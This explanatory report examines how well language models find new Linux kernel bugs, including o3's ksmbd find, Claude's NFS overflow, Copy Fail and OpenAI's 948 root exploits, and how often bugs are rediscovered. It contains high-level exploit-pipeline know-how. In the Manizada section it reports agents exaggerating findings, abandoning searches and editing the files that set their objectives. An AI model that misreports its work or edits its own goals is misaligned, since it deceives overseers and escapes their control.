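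An attacker can also reuse an exploit as kernels change. The agent adapted all 17 exploits to a newer version of the same kernel branch, at a median cost of about $12, and to a neighbouring branch for about $33. The danger is limited because these exploits start from an app that is already on the phone, so the attacker must first persuade someone to install it or break in by another route.

The same work is useful to defenders because the kernel's CVE team issues thousands of CVEs a year without saying which flaws an attacker could exploit. Reducing 10,301 CVEs to 152 candidates cost less than $1,200 in model fees. A phone maker could run the same screening, have an agent test the candidates on its own kernels, and prioritize fixes for the bugs that an app can trigger.

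## Which new kernel bugs have models found, and how good is the evidence?

Since 2025, several researchers have published kernel flaws that they believed were new and credited wholly or partly to a language model. Individual cases are easier to judge than totals such as OpenAI's 948, because a reader can follow one bug from the prompt to the fix. The flaws below are all real, and developers have fixed them. The models' contribution is less certain, because some finders published their prompts and failed runs while others published almost nothing.

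### Heelan's experiment with o3

In 2025, Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the kernel's file-sharing server, when OpenAI released o3. He had already found a use-after-free by hand, CVE-2025-37778, in the code for logging in through Kerberos, a common authentication system, and he used it as a benchmark. He thought he could explain the bug to a colleague in ten minutes, but to find it, o3 would have to notice that the code could free a user's record, that some paths never replaced the record, and that other code might still use it.

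Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code: the login routine, the functions it calls up to three levels deep, and the code that opens and closes connections. He chose three levels because the benchmark bug required it, so his knowledge of that bug shaped the input, although an automated tool could select code for any other command in the same way. The prompt described ksmbd and how attackers might reach it, asked for use-after-free bugs, and urged o3 to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools, so it could not look anything up.

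In 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos bug 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and raised 28 false alarms. These total 102, perhaps because some runs contained more than one report. Fewer than a quarter of the reported bugs were real. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it. Heelan described o3 as two to three times better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the approximate 95% interval for the difference in their success rates runs from −1 to 11 percentage points, so the two models may have been equally good.

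Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of the server's commands, about 12,000 lines. In another 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos bug only once, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. But one of the other reports described a bug Heelan did not know about, the use-after-free in the logoff code that became CVE-2025-37899.

The new bug involved the same record as the Kerberos bug that Heelan used as a benchmark. A reader commented under Heelan's post that the resemblance was unsurprising, since Heelan had been testing for a closely related flaw. But the prompt did not describe the Kerberos bug, so o3 could not have copied the idea from it. More likely, ksmbd's code for handling this record was carelessly written in several places, which made it a good place to search.

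The new report also showed Heelan that his own fix for the Kerberos bug was inadequate. He had proposed clearing the pointer to the record after freeing it. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because a second connection could use the record just before the pointer was cleared. When Heelan reread o3's reports on the Kerberos bug, he found that some proposed the same fix and others explained why it was inadequate. This is good evidence of analysis, since o3 had pointed out a problem that an expert on the code had overlooked.

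Heelan still had to pick out the useful report, and he put the ratio of useful to useless output at about 1 to 50. He already knew from an earlier ksmbd bug that two connections could share a session, and someone without that experience might have dismissed the report.

Recall is unlikely to explain the find because no earlier description of the logoff bug is known, though o3's training data may have included descriptions of similar mistakes elsewhere in ksmbd. Heelan's account does not describe a crash, so the evidence that the bug is real is his reading of the code and the developers' fix.

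### Carlini's search of the whole kernel

Heelan chose one small part of the kernel, whereas Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude Code search all of it. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reproduces a script similar to his. For each source file, the script gave the model a prompt with a statement that it was playing in a hacking competition, a hint to look at that file, and a request for the most serious vulnerability. Because the script gave the same hint for every file, the hints didn't show the model where the real bugs were.

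Carlini's main example is a bug in the kernel's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. The server saved a copy of its last reply in a 112-byte buffer, but a reply refusing to lock a file could be up to 1,056 bytes long. An attacker who controlled two client machines could provoke such a reply and make the server write up to 944 bytes past the end of the buffer.

There is good outside evidence that this bug is real. In *nfsd*, the kernel developer Jeff Layton (2026) explained the flaw and posted a fix on 24 February 2026. He credited Carlini with reporting the bug and testing the patch. Red Hat rates the bug "Important" in *CVE-2026-31402*. But Layton's patch does not mention Claude, so the evidence that a model found the bug comes from Carlini, who works for the model's developer.

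Some of the published dates are wrong or doubtful. Red Hat, in an article on AI and security, gives 3 April as the date of discovery. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-31402* (2026), the CVE record appeared that day, more than five weeks after the public fix. The claim that the bug was 23 years old is also slightly off. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* dates the bug to March 2003, but the change it quotes is from 22 September 2003. That change created the buffer, with locking to be added later. Layton suspects that the bug arrived with locking, which would make it younger still.

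The NFS bug probably didn't come from a memorised report, since nobody is known to have published one. Carlini also tried two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they found only a small fraction of what Claude Opus 4.6 found. The faulty NFS code had been public for two decades, so seeing it in training was evidently not enough.

*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* lists five kernel bugs that Carlini had fixed or reported. Carlini said in his talk that he had "a number of" remotely exploitable heap buffer overflows, a kind of out-of-bounds write. Of the five, only the NFS bug and one in ksmbd clearly fit that description. He may have had others that were not yet public.

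The sources disagree about which model found the ksmbd overflow. The article credits Claude Opus 4.6 with all of Carlini's finds, but Anthropic's own record of the bug, *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV*, credits Claude Mythos Preview. According to the record, the bug was found on 14 February 2026, reported to the kernel's security team on 16 February, and fixed on 23 February. The report included a proof of concept and a patch, and the kernel's memory-error detector confirmed the illegal write.

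Carlini also had "several hundred crashes" that he had not had time to check. Many crashes can come from one bug, so it is unknown how many vulnerabilities, if any, these add to the five.

The five bugs don't show that the model was usually wrong, either. When a Hacker News commenter treated them as the only valid results among more than a thousand reports, the article's author, posting as mtlynch, replied that Carlini had not reviewed most of the crashes. Carlini had presumably rejected some, but outsiders don't know how many, so they can't calculate how often Claude's reports were right. In his 2026 slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman puts the error rate of the "best" models at a quarter. The slides don't define an error, so that figure can't be applied to Carlini's crashes.

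### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let an ordinary user become root by altering the kernel's in-memory copy of a file they had permission only to read. The security company Theori announced it on 29 April 2026. The announcement, Xint's *Copy Fail*, has the words "found by Xint Code" at the top. Xint Code is Theori's commercial bug-finding tool. Further down, the announcement calls the discovery "AI-assisted" and credits the starting idea to a Theori researcher, Taeyang Lee.

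*Copy Fail*, Theori's technical account, includes the company's instruction to the tool (Im, 2026). Theori asked it to examine every part of the kernel's cryptography code that ordinary programs could reach. The instruction also included Lee's "key observation" that one system call can pass the kernel's cached copies of read-only files into that code. The scan took about an hour and ranked Copy Fail as its most serious finding.

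Lee's observation was a large hint. Copy Fail depended on three things:

- ordinary users could feed cached file data into the cryptography code;
- a change in 2017 had placed some of that data in memory that the code could write to;
- one encryption routine wrote four bytes past the end of its proper output.

Lee supplied the first. The tool had to find the other two and recognise that the combination was dangerous, which developers had failed to do for almost nine years. That is a substantial contribution, but finding the bug with no hint would have been much harder. Im does not report that Theori ran the tool again without Lee's observation, which would have let readers judge how much the observation mattered.

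Lee also knew this code well, having fixed a different bug in the same encryption routine in an earlier patch, *crypto*. NVD listed that bug on 4 February 2026 (*CVE-2026-23060*, 2026), almost seven weeks before Theori reported Copy Fail. If Xint Code had web access, it could have read Lee's patch and learned that the routine was fragile. But Lee had apparently fixed the earlier bug without noticing the more serious flaw, which suggests that the tool added something to what Lee knew.

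General background could also have helped. In *CVE-2026-31431*, the kernel developer Eric Biggers (2026) wrote that the interface through which users reach the cryptography code had been causing "regular CVEs" since 2010. He also called the way it shares file data without copying it "really dangerous". A model that had read such complaints would have had good reason to look there, but would still have needed to find the bug.

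Outsiders can easily confirm that Copy Fail is real, because Theori published a working exploit. James (2026) wrote in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* that Theori's promotion implies the tool did "most of the work", but James did not know whether this was true. James later quoted Brian Pak of Theori as saying that the company had sent the kernel's security team a working exploit with its report. That confirms what Theori knew when it reported the bug, but not how much of that knowledge came from the tool.

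The announcement overstates how many systems were vulnerable. It says the exploit works on every Linux distribution since 2017, though Theori directly tested four. Biggers pointed out that it did not work on the long-term kernel 6.1, because developers had removed a feature it required the year before, apparently by accident.

Copy Fail was, as far as anyone has shown, a zero-day when Theori reported it on 23 March, but it no longer was when Theori announced it. The fix entered the mainline kernel on 1 April, and Walter (2026) asked about it on a public mailing list on 14 April, in *6.18.22*. The fix's explanation described it as a simplification and did not mention security, so most readers would not have realised what it repaired.

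Im does not name the language model behind Xint Code, so readers cannot check its training cutoff. This makes it hard to tell whether the model recalled Copy Fail from its training data, but nobody has produced an earlier description of the bug.

### Two overflows in the file-sharing server

A day before Theori's announcement, Asim Viladi Oglu Manizada published *Getting LLMs Drunk to Find Remote Linux Kernel OOB Writes (and More)* (2026), an account of more than 20 CVEs found with a team of AI agents. It gives most prominence to CVE-2026-31432 and CVE-2026-31433, two out-of-bounds writes in ksmbd. An attacker could trigger either over the network without a password if the server offered guest access.

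In both bugs, the server added an operation's data to its reply without checking that it fitted. A client can combine several operations in one request, and the first may use nearly all the space reserved for the reply, leaving too little for the next. Manizada calls these "boring overflows" that needed only focused expert attention. Because the two are so alike, finding one would have made the other much easier to find.

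Manizada directed the agents at ksmbd and built the program that organised their work, which included a separate step to verify findings. An altered version of Qwen 3.5 27B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, found the bugs after searching ksmbd repeatedly for a couple of days. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found them much faster when Manizada ran it in the same program. The second result makes a lucky guess by one model unlikely, but it isn't strong evidence against recall, because both models could have learned from the same public material.

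Doyensec's *ksmbd vulnerability research* (January 2025) called ksmbd "a great target", Heelan published his work on it later that year, and developers fixed many of its bugs in public. Models trained in 2026 could have learned from this material which mistakes to expect in ksmbd. Nobody is known to have published these two bugs beforehand, so any help from training more likely came from general knowledge of ksmbd than from recall of the bugs themselves.

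The kernel project's description, in OSV's *CVE-2026-31433*, confirms that the server lacked a necessary check in one of the two cases. Manizada triggered the other bug in a laboratory, where the overflow damaged neighbouring kernel data. This test does not prove that an attacker could exploit the bug on an ordinary server. Manizada did not take control of the machine, and expected even a toy exploit to need an artificial setup with modern defences switched off.

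Manizada found that every leading model eventually exaggerated its findings or tried to abandon a search it was struggling with. Some agents edited the files that set their objectives. Manizada therefore kept the grading outside the agents' control. The account does not include the number of false reports about ksmbd, so readers cannot compare the agents' accuracy with o3's.

### The traffic-control bug

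In July 2026, STAR Labs, a Singapore security company, published a bug in the part of the kernel that decides when and in what order to send network packets. One routine could look up a packet-handling rule while another freed it, creating a use-after-free that depended on exact timing. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, identifies the finder as Lee Jia Jie, an intern who had not worked on the Linux kernel before.

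Jia Jie used AI to find the bug, write a program that triggered it, and make the timing easier to hit. He also relied on his own judgement, especially for fine-tuning, because the AI had "clear blind spots". The first way of triggering the bug required full administrator rights, so the exploit used another that was available to ordinary users on systems with user namespaces enabled. Jia Jie prepared the exploit for TyphoonPwn 2026, a hacking contest, and it succeeded in all ten attempts on a laptop like the one used there.

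The exploit never ran in the contest because Jia Jie was eighth in the queue and three earlier entrants won all the prizes. A few days later, Jia Jie learned that KyleBot, which Mascellino describes as an AI system, had reported the same bug two days before the contest. STAR Labs gives no date for Jia Jie's own discovery, so it is unclear who found the bug first. Developers had already fixed the bug when Mascellino's article appeared on 28 July with "0-Day" in its headline.

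The bug (CVE-2026-53264) was almost certainly real and exploitable, but the model's part in finding it is poorly documented. STAR Labs does not name the model or publish the prompts, and says only that AI found the bug "without much extra context". The model may have been given a whole directory to search or just one suspicious function. It is also unclear whether the model could search the web, so it may have read a related patch or discussion.

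Jia Jie later found two more exploitable bugs in the kernel's performance-monitoring code. One was a variant of the traffic-control bug, found by searching for the same mistake elsewhere. STAR Labs reports that Jia Jie found the other while testing different tools, but gives few details of how either search worked.

### Do a bug's age, CVE number or fix date show that it was new?

A bug's age shows how long the faulty code existed, but not whether anyone had reported it. The ipset bug had been in the kernel for thirteen years, and syzbot publicly reported it before anyone fixed it. Age is better evidence of how hard a bug is to find. A flaw that has survived two decades of review and automated testing may be hard to spot, although it may also be in code that few people examined. The traffic-control bug was two or three years old, yet Jia Jie and KyleBot had both found it by late May 2026.

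A CVE number is even weaker evidence of novelty, because a kernel CVE mainly records that developers fixed a flaw. It is also weak evidence of importance. Copy Fail and Manizada's two bugs have consecutive numbers, but Copy Fail gave root access on many widely used systems, while the other two affected an optional server that is off by default.

If developers wrote a fix in response to a model's own report, the fix had to come after the model's training cutoff. Its date shows that the model could not have memorised the fix, but it is not evidence that the model discovered the bug. That depends on whether any public trace of the bug predates the model's find. For Copy Fail and the traffic-control bug, the fix can't be compared with a training cutoff, because the finders did not name their models.

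A dated checksum can help show that a finder knew about a bug before it was patched, but only if the checksum predates the patch. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PVD37V09* (2026) describes another kernel bug, for which the maintainers received the report and released a patch on 12 May. Anthropic registered its checksum on 13 May, so the checksum doesn't prove that Anthropic knew about the bug before the patch, though the maintainers' copy of the report could.

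### Which case is best documented?

| Bug | What the model received | Outside confirmation | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-37899 (ksmbd logoff) | 12,000 lines of code and a request for use-after-free bugs | Developers fixed it | No crash described |
| CVE-2026-31402 (NFS) | Each kernel file in turn, with the same prompt | Layton explained and fixed it | No run log or count of rejected reports |
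| CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | The cryptography code and Lee's observation | Developers fixed it and the exploit is public | Model unnamed, and no run without the hint |
| CVE-2026-31432 and CVE-2026-31433 (ksmbd) | ksmbd, searched repeatedly | Developers fixed both | No count of false reports |
| CVE-2026-53264 (traffic control) | Not stated | Developers fixed it | Model and prompt unpublished |

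Heelan's is the best-documented discovery. He named the model, published the prompts and code, quoted the report that revealed the new bug, and stated how often o3 succeeded and failed. Because o3 had no tools, readers can rule out web search without a log. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, although Heelan had to regenerate the file of code before publishing it and warns that results may differ slightly. Repeating it with a newer model would provide weaker evidence, since that model's training data may include Heelan's post.

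The new bug appeared in one report among 100 runs, in code that an expert had chosen, and the same expert recognised its value. This result is good evidence that o3 could find a new kernel bug, but it doesn't show that o3 could do so reliably or search the kernel unaided.

Carlini's NFS bug is better evidence than Heelan's bug for the broader claim that a model can find serious flaws without being told where to look. It also has more detailed outside confirmation, from Layton's patch. If Carlini published the log of the run that found the bug and the number of reports he rejected, it would probably become the best evidence overall.

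## How many of the bugs had someone else already found?

OpenAI counted 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities, too many for a reader to trace each one from prompt to fix. By the time OpenAI finished analysing its run, developers had fixed 61 of them, and people were openly discussing 299. Some of these fixes and discussions came from OpenAI's own reports, and others came from developers working independently. To estimate how many bugs were new, readers need to separate the two and know whether 948 is the right total.

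### From 2,308 suspicions to 948 vulnerabilities

OpenAI ran the search in mid-October 2026 and published the results on 4 November. Scout agents first chose 5,034 areas of the kernel to examine, according to Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*. These areas contained 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code. Within 12 hours, agents had flagged 2,308 possible flaws in them.

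Other agents then wrote programs to trigger the flaws in virtual machines with memory-error detectors. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724 of the flaws, or 75%. The remaining 584 may still be real, because the agents lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm them.

Next, the agents tried to turn the reproduced flaws into attacks on an ordinary Linux system with standard defences on. They produced 1,169 exploits that gained root access and 291 programs that leaked information. After OpenAI merged duplicates, 948 vulnerabilities had a working root exploit.

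Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) describes the merging as "an analysis of variants and necessary fixes". This suggests that OpenAI grouped exploits that the same fix would stop, much as the CVE rules do. For the imaginary Plum bug, one exploit might close the connection directly, while another might end the program that opened it. If one fix to Plum's closing routine stops both, they are two exploits for one vulnerability.

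Merging removed 221 of the 1,169 exploits, or 19%. OpenAI's pipeline wrote its own candidate patches, so if OpenAI merged exploits by patch, the way the models wrote those patches would have affected the total. For example, one broad patch might cover two bugs that a developer would fix separately.

The 1,724 reproduced flaws probably include duplicates too. If the share of duplicates were the same as among the exploits, about 1,400 of the flaws would be distinct.

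Double counting can also happen when an exploit uses a different bug from the one assigned. Antipov reports that in an early run, 20 of 200 successful exploits reached root through another vulnerability. If several of those used the same bug, OpenAI would have counted it several times under different names. OpenAI tightened its checks after noticing the problem. At the early run's rate, about 117 of October's exploits would have used the wrong bug, but the stricter checks should have made the real number much smaller.

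According to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), one agent's attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept crashing, and the agent traced the crashes to a bug in QEMU, the software that simulated the test machine. It included the QEMU bug in its findings, and an agent at the next stage wrote an exploit for it. The bug was real but does not belong in a count of kernel bugs.

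OpenNET also reports that 21 of the root exploits, about 2% of the total, worked in the restricted environment that Google uses for kernelCTF. Most of the flaws therefore probably depend on features that a locked-down system disables. Still, 21 is a large number for the bounty programme, whose participants had demonstrated 26 such exploits in all of 2026.

Some news coverage treated all the bugs as fixed. Fadilpašić (2026) did so in the title *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, and Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, wrote that the model "found and fixed" the flaws. Leong more accurately described the pipeline as one in which agents drafted candidate patches for people to review. Developers had fixed 61 of the bugs in the mainline, or 6% of the total.

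The accounts differ on how much of that review was done. OpenNET reports that a person checked every exploit and patch. Antipov and Radar Digital say that people review a finding before OpenAI sends it to the maintainers, and OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious. If they are right, people may not yet have reviewed many of the 948.

### What changed between July and October

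OpenAI had made a similar search in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Radar Digital gives the results of both:

| Run | Vulnerabilities with a root exploit | Cost | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
| October 2026 | 948 | $1,213,430 | about $1,280 |

The October run found 5.7 times as many vulnerabilities for 2.4 times the money. Extra spending usually yields fewer bugs per dollar as a search goes on, because the easy ones run out. Developers had also spent the three months between the runs fixing kernel bugs. The lower cost per vulnerability is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's system improved. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model, under the heading "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities". Changes to the pipeline could also have contributed, and running both models in the same pipeline with the same budget would separate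 the two effects.

The accounts also differ on which model was used in October. Radar Digital describes an unreleased cybersecurity model, while OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. This matters for judging recall because the models may have different training cutoffs.

Some of October's bugs may not have been new even to OpenAI. If developers had not yet fixed a bug from the July run, the October agents could have found it again. At most 166 of the 948 could be such repeats, so at least 782 were not among the vulnerabilities OpenAI had exploited in July.

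### What could the agents have known?

According to Antipov, the agents studied current kernel code in an isolated environment. If "isolated" means they had no network connection, they could not have looked up a crash report or a patch during the run. But the word can also describe a test machine that only prevents an exploit from damaging anything outside it, and such a machine may still have web access.

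Using current code is better evidence against recall, provided the agents read the latest mainline kernel. If they read the source of the Linux distribution on which OpenAI tested the exploits, the mainline might already have contained fixes for some of the bugs. OpenAI could settle this by naming the commit the agents examined. Anyone could then check whether each of the 61 fixes came before or after that commit.

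Even if a bug is unfixed, the model's training data could include a syzbot crash report or an unmerged patch for it. The source code may also contain hints, such as a developer's comment that a routine does not handle some case safely.

The agents may also have received descriptions of older bugs. If the October pipeline started from old CVE records, as the system OpenAI built with Trail of Bits did, some of the 948 would be variants of those bugs.

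### What the 403 public bugs can show

OpenAI spent ten days running the search and analysing the results. By the end, 61 bugs had been fixed in the kernel, 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion, Radar Digital reports. If no bug belongs to more than one group, 403 of the 948 were public or close to it, which is 43%. But the groups may overlap, since kernel developers usually discuss a patch in public before they merge it. If the 299 include all the fixed bugs and all those with patches in preparation, the share is 32%. Fadilpašić describes a third of the flaws as under public discussion, which fits the 299 alone.

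Neither percentage is a rediscovery rate. Suppose OpenAI's agents found the Plum bug on 15 October and OpenAI reported it on 20 October. By the end of the month the bug is public, but it could have become public in several ways:

| First public trace of the Plum bug | Explanation | Was it new to the public when the agents found it? |
|---|---|---|
| A syzbot crash report on 1 October | Prior public knowledge | No |
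| Another researcher's patch on 18 October | Parallel discovery | Yes |
| OpenAI's own report on 20 October | OpenAI's disclosure | Yes |

A bug with the first history is a rediscovery, and one with the last history is an ordinary new discovery that OpenAI made public. For a bug with the middle history, both finders deserve credit, and the patch suggests that other people could find the bug at about the same time.

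OpenAI's totals include an unknown mixture of these. According to Radar Digital, the totals partly reflect the independent work of Linux developers, so OpenAI's reports cannot explain all of them, but they could explain a large share. OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports, and under the kernel's rules, reporters should treat bugs found with AI as public. If OpenAI followed those rules by writing to open mailing lists, its reports would have started many of the 299 discussions.

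Anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the 403 could therefore be rediscoveries. The other 545 may not all have been new to everyone either. Another researcher might have reported one in confidence, or an attacker might have been using one in secret, and neither would leave a public trace.

If OpenAI published the list of 948 bugs once fixes were available, outsiders could narrow this range by picking 100 at random and finding the earliest public trace of each. Their estimate of the share that were rediscoveries would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, even if that share were close to half.

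The share of rediscoveries also affects how much the findings are worth. OpenAI compared its costs with past prizes at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN. At those rates, according to Antipov, 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. But contests generally pay less, or nothing, for bugs the software's developers already know about. If all 403 public bugs were already known, the remaining 545 would be worth between $10.9 million and $38.2 million at the same rates.

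### How often do people find the same bug?

Researchers tried to measure rediscovery long before language models could find kernel bugs, partly because of a dispute over government secrecy. An intelligence agency that knows of a flaw can keep it for spying or tell the developers so they can fix it. Keeping it secret is more dangerous if somebody else is likely to find it soon.

In 2005, Andy Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins and found that just under 8% of the vulnerabilities had more than one independent finder. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying vulnerabilities in a year. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more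 than 4,300 vulnerabilities in web browsers, Android and other software. They estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The RAND researchers could count a rediscovery only when it became public, so they missed cases where a second finder also kept the flaw secret. Herr and colleagues used records of duplicate reports, many of them about popular programs whose makers pay for bug reports. Many people search such programs at once, so duplicates are more likely.

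Duplicates now seem to arrive much faster, within days of each other according to Kroah-Hartman. If even a tenth of OpenAI's 403 public bugs were parallel discoveries, other people would have found about 4% of the 948 within a few weeks, a much faster rate than RAND's 5.7% in a year.

One rough estimate is that about 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. The share of reports that are duplicates can be higher or lower than the share of bugs that several people found. Suppose the kernel's security team receives 100 reports and 30 of them repeat an earlier one, so the team learns of 70 bugs. If no bug had more than two reports, 30 of the 70, or 43%, had two finders. But if all 30 repeats concerned the same bug, only one of the 70 had more than one finder.

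We should expect more duplicates because more people are searching for bugs and they are finding more. TechSpot (2026) describes a graph by Kroah-Hartman in which the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release averaged about 500 between versions 6.9 and 6.19 and has since risen to nearly 2,000. The number of reports may have grown even faster, because each flaw should receive only one CVE number however many people report it. Duplicates are also more likely because many searchers use the same few models with similar prompts and read the same articles about which parts of the kernel are fragile.

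A single searcher can also produce duplicates. The Ethereum Foundation's *triage is the product* (2026) describes agents that "keep rediscovering the same closed issue" and reporting it again. These repeats show that an agent reliably reaches the same conclusion, but they aren't evidence that an independent group would find the bug. Researchers estimating a rediscovery rate should therefore count finders rather than reports, and treat several runs of one pipeline as one finder.

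### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Two finders may also have followed the same clue. After Theori announced Copy Fail in April 2026, researchers published two related kernel flaws called Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. Both give an ordinary user root access in the same way as Copy Fail, but they are in the kernel's network code rather than its cryptography interface.

The fix for Copy Fail did not remove Dirty Frag, and Fragnesia needed its own fix. Under the CVE rules they are therefore separate vulnerabilities, and whoever found them found new bugs. But the discoveries may not have been independent, because Copy Fail's announcement had made it public that the kernel sometimes places cached file data in memory that other code can write to. A person or model that read it could look for other places where this happens. That is a strong clue, much like the observation Taeyang Lee gave Theori's tool before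 it found Copy Fail.

Suppose three researchers each find Dirty Frag. The first had started studying the network code in March and recorded the flaw before Theori's announcement, so that discovery was independent of Copy Fail. The second read the announcement, searched the whole kernel for similar mistakes and found a variant, though recognising the same mistake in different code took a good deal of work. The third had heard that someone had found a bug like Copy Fail in the code for encrypted network traffic, so that discovery depended on the earlier finder, even though nobody had revealed the faulty line.

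An experiment could measure how much the clue helps a model. Testers would choose a model with a training cutoff before Copy Fail became public, block its web access and give it the vulnerable network code. In half the runs, they would also give it the Copy Fail announcement. If the model found Dirty Frag equally often in both groups, the announcement would not explain its success. If it found the bug only after reading the announcement, it would be applying a known idea to new code. The same test for Fragnesia would need a third group of runs with a description of Dirty Frag, the closer precedent.

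Shared clues also raise rediscovery rates. If ten groups search for relatives of Copy Fail in the same week, several will probably find the same one, but they might not have found it that week without the Copy Fail announcement. A rate based on such a week would be too high for an obscure bug with no famous relative, but realistic for the variants people look for after every major disclosure.

### Should maintainers keep model-found bugs secret?

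When someone privately reports a serious flaw, the people who know about it may agree to an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret while developers prepare a fix. Jacob Bachmeyer argued on the oss-security mailing list that bugs found by models are already effectively public. If he is right, an embargo hides such a bug from users and administrators but not from attackers.

After dealing with security problems in several open-source projects, Madhavapeddy (2026) argued on Mastodon that agents can now write exploits from just the "rumour" of a bug, so an attacker may only need to know that a bug exists. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the practical conclusion as a need for faster patches and releases. Madhavapeddy was writing about open source in general, but the kernel is especially exposed because so much of its development is public, and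 an unusual patch or an urgent request for review could suggest that a bug exists.

Bachmeyer's argument, if correct, applies even when everyone keeps the secret, because other people will find the bug without any help. Madhavapeddy's applies only once some information has leaked, but then it applies even to a bug that nobody else was close to finding. Two groups finding the same bug with no contact and no shared clue would support Bachmeyer, whereas an agent finding a bug quickly after hearing where to look would support Madhavapeddy. We can infer little from the agent's success about how likely an uninformed searcher would be to find the same bug.

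OpenAI's runs are some evidence against the strongest version of Bachmeyer's claim. At least 782 of October's vulnerabilities were not among those exploited in July, although the July run used a strong model and cost more than half a million dollars. Developers may have introduced a few of the 782 after July, and the two runs may have covered different code. Still, the results suggest that someone with a weaker model or a smaller budget would miss many of the bugs the best system finds. For those bugs, an embargo could protect users for a while.

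It probably would not protect them for long. OpenAI's results improved greatly in three months, and other developers' models are improving too. An attacker also needs only one good exploit, so would not have to pay for a search that finds 948. These are reasons for short embargoes on flaws that are hard to find, and for immediate disclosure of those that several people have already reported.

Secrecy also makes duplicates more common, because finders can't check for confidential reports. Each new finder repeats the work, and the security team has to recognise that the reports describe the same bug. Public reporting avoids this, but it informs attackers before users have a fix. That risk could be high when a single run finds hundreds of bugs, because maintainers can't fix them all at once. OpenAI decided to send the most serious findings first, which reduces the delay for those bugs.

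### Can duplicates show how many bugs remain?

Duplicates are a burden to maintainers, but they can help estimate how many bugs remain. Few may be left if separate searches keep finding the same bugs, but there are probably many more if the searches almost never overlap. Biologists use this idea to estimate animal populations, in a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

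For bugs, let *n*₁ be the number that one search finds, *n*₂ the number that a second finds, and *m* the number that both find. The share of the second group that the first search had already found is *m*/*n*₂. If the second group is a fair sample of all the bugs, the first search should have found about the same share of the total, *N*. So *n*₁/*N* is about equal to *m*/*n*₂, which gives

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

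Suppose one team finds 60 bugs in the kernel's network code and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The first team found 20 of the second team's 50 bugs, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the bugs, there are 60 / 0.4 = 150 in total. The teams have found 90 different bugs between them, so about 60 remain.

The calculation assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, which is never true of software. Suppose the network code has 100 easy bugs and 900 hard ones, and each team has a 50% chance of finding any easy bug and a 1% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team finds 50 easy bugs and 9 hard ones, for a total of 59. About 25 bugs are found by both teams, almost all of them easy. The formula gives 59 × 59 / 25, or about 139 bugs, when there are really 1,000. The estimate is too low because the teams overlap a lot on the easy bugs, and the formula assumes that a large overlap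 means they have found most of the bugs.

The size of this error depends on how much the chances vary. If both searches have the same chance of finding any given bug, the estimate comes out at roughly

*N* / (1 + *c*²),

where *c* is the standard deviation of those chances divided by their average. When all bugs are equally easy to find, *c* is zero and the estimate is right. In the example *c*² is about 6.2, so the formula finds only about a seventh of the bugs.

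Two language models are likely to have this problem, because they learned from similar text and tend to find similar bugs. In the CyberGym experiments, GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found 7, with 4 in common. The formula gives a total of about 39 in the 431 projects they searched. The models together found 25, so only about 14 would remain, which is almost certainly far too few. The estimate is also fragile because the overlap is small. With 3 bugs in common it would be 51, and with 5 it would be 31.

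The estimate can also be too high. If one team mostly searches Wi-Fi drivers and the other mostly searches firewall code, they will share few bugs even if each finds many. If they find 60 and 50 bugs with only 2 in common, the formula gives an estimated total of 1,500. The estimate also rises if the teams describe the same bug differently and nobody notices, because the counted overlap is then too small.

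OpenAI's two runs could provide a better estimate for the kernel if OpenAI first removed the July bugs that developers had fixed before October. Suppose 100 of the 166 July bugs were still in the kernel, and the 948 bugs found in October included 80 of them. The estimated total would be 100 × 948 / 80, or 1,185 bugs, of which the October run would have missed 237. Both runs used OpenAI models and probably favoured the same easy bugs, so 1,185 would be better treated as a minimum. It would also cover only the code that both runs searched.

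Dividing such a figure by 7%, the share of the code that October's agents examined, would not give a figure for the whole kernel either. The scouts chose that code because it looked promising, so the rest probably has fewer exploitable bugs per line. Results also varied by target when the Ethereum Foundation ran its agents. Almost no reports about mature, heavily audited code survived checking, while more did for code that fewer people had explored.

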